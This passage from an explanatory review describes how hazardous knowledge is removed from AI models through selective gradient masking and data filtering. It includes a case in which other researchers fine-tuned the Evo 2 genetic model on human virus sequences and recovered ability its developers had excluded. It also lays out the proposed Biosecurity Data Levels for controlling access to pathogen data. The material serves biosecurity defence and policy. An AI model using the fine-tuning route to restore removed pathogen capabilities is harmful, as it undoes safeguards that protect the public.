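The method also isolates much of what the model learns from hazardous text that nobody labelled. Once the reserved weights begin to specialize in a subject, the model relies mostly on them to predict text about it, so unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model trained on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as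 an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, the model would have learned Spanish from all 144 million. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but preserved more knowledge of the related subjects than the strict filter did.

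The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model on biology, the same as a strictly filtered model. A weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and one treated with RMU needed only 13 million. The main advantage of masking over strict filtering is therefore that the model keeps more useful knowledge. However, the masked model learns everything other than biology 5% to 6% less efficiently.

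Like the earlier studies, this one tested harmless topics and measured the models mainly by how well they predicted text. Shilov and colleagues expect that a masked model, like a filtered one, could still use hazardous knowledge from its prompt.

One training run also produces two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. A developer could offer the full version to approved researchers and the reduced version to everyone else, which is a form of per-user control over trained knowledge. But the developer then has to protect the full version from theft.

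### Restricting access to hazardous datasets

A developer who leaves data out of training cannot stop someone else from adding it later. The developers of Evo 2, a model that works with genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. The model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on sequences of human viruses and recovered some of the missing ability.

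*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason to control the data themselves. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), based on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
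| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, activity logs, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity, hardware keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, secure research environment |
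| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known forms | Advance screening of users, secure research environment with the strictest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their programs to the data instead of downloading it. Staff check the results before releasing them, and the scientists cannot take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way, but seldom at the scale of training a large AI model.

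The rules would cover only newly created data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that nobody can recall dangerous data once they are on the open web, and reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the approach. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) argued for it to a wider audience in the journal *Science*.

One objection is that such controls would hold up legitimate research. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues cite the US National Institutes of Health, which restricted access to people's genetic data to protect their privacy. Its committees can take months to consider a request, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that they can hardly appeal. The proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines, an appeals process, and an independent board that does not also fund the research. Secure environments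 are expensive too, so the government would have to pay to build one that small laboratories could use.

The proposal may also assign some data to the wrong level. Its levels are based on the assumption that a model learns most about danger from experiments that measure what a virus does, and less from its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If larger models can do this for dangerous traits, restricting the experimental results will achieve less, and the board would have to tighten access to the much larger body of sequence data. Lawfare interviewed some of the proposal's supporters about the difficulty of classifying data by what an AI system could learn from it instead of by the pathogen it describes.

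A laboratory in a country without such rules could still publish the same kind of data openly. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological research adopts similar rules.

The hardest case is a new epidemic, because researchers need to share data within days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about the first weeks of the pandemic, although its author supports tiered controls in general. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But somebody has to decide whether an outbreak is significant, and in the first weeks scientists may need the restricted data to judge that.
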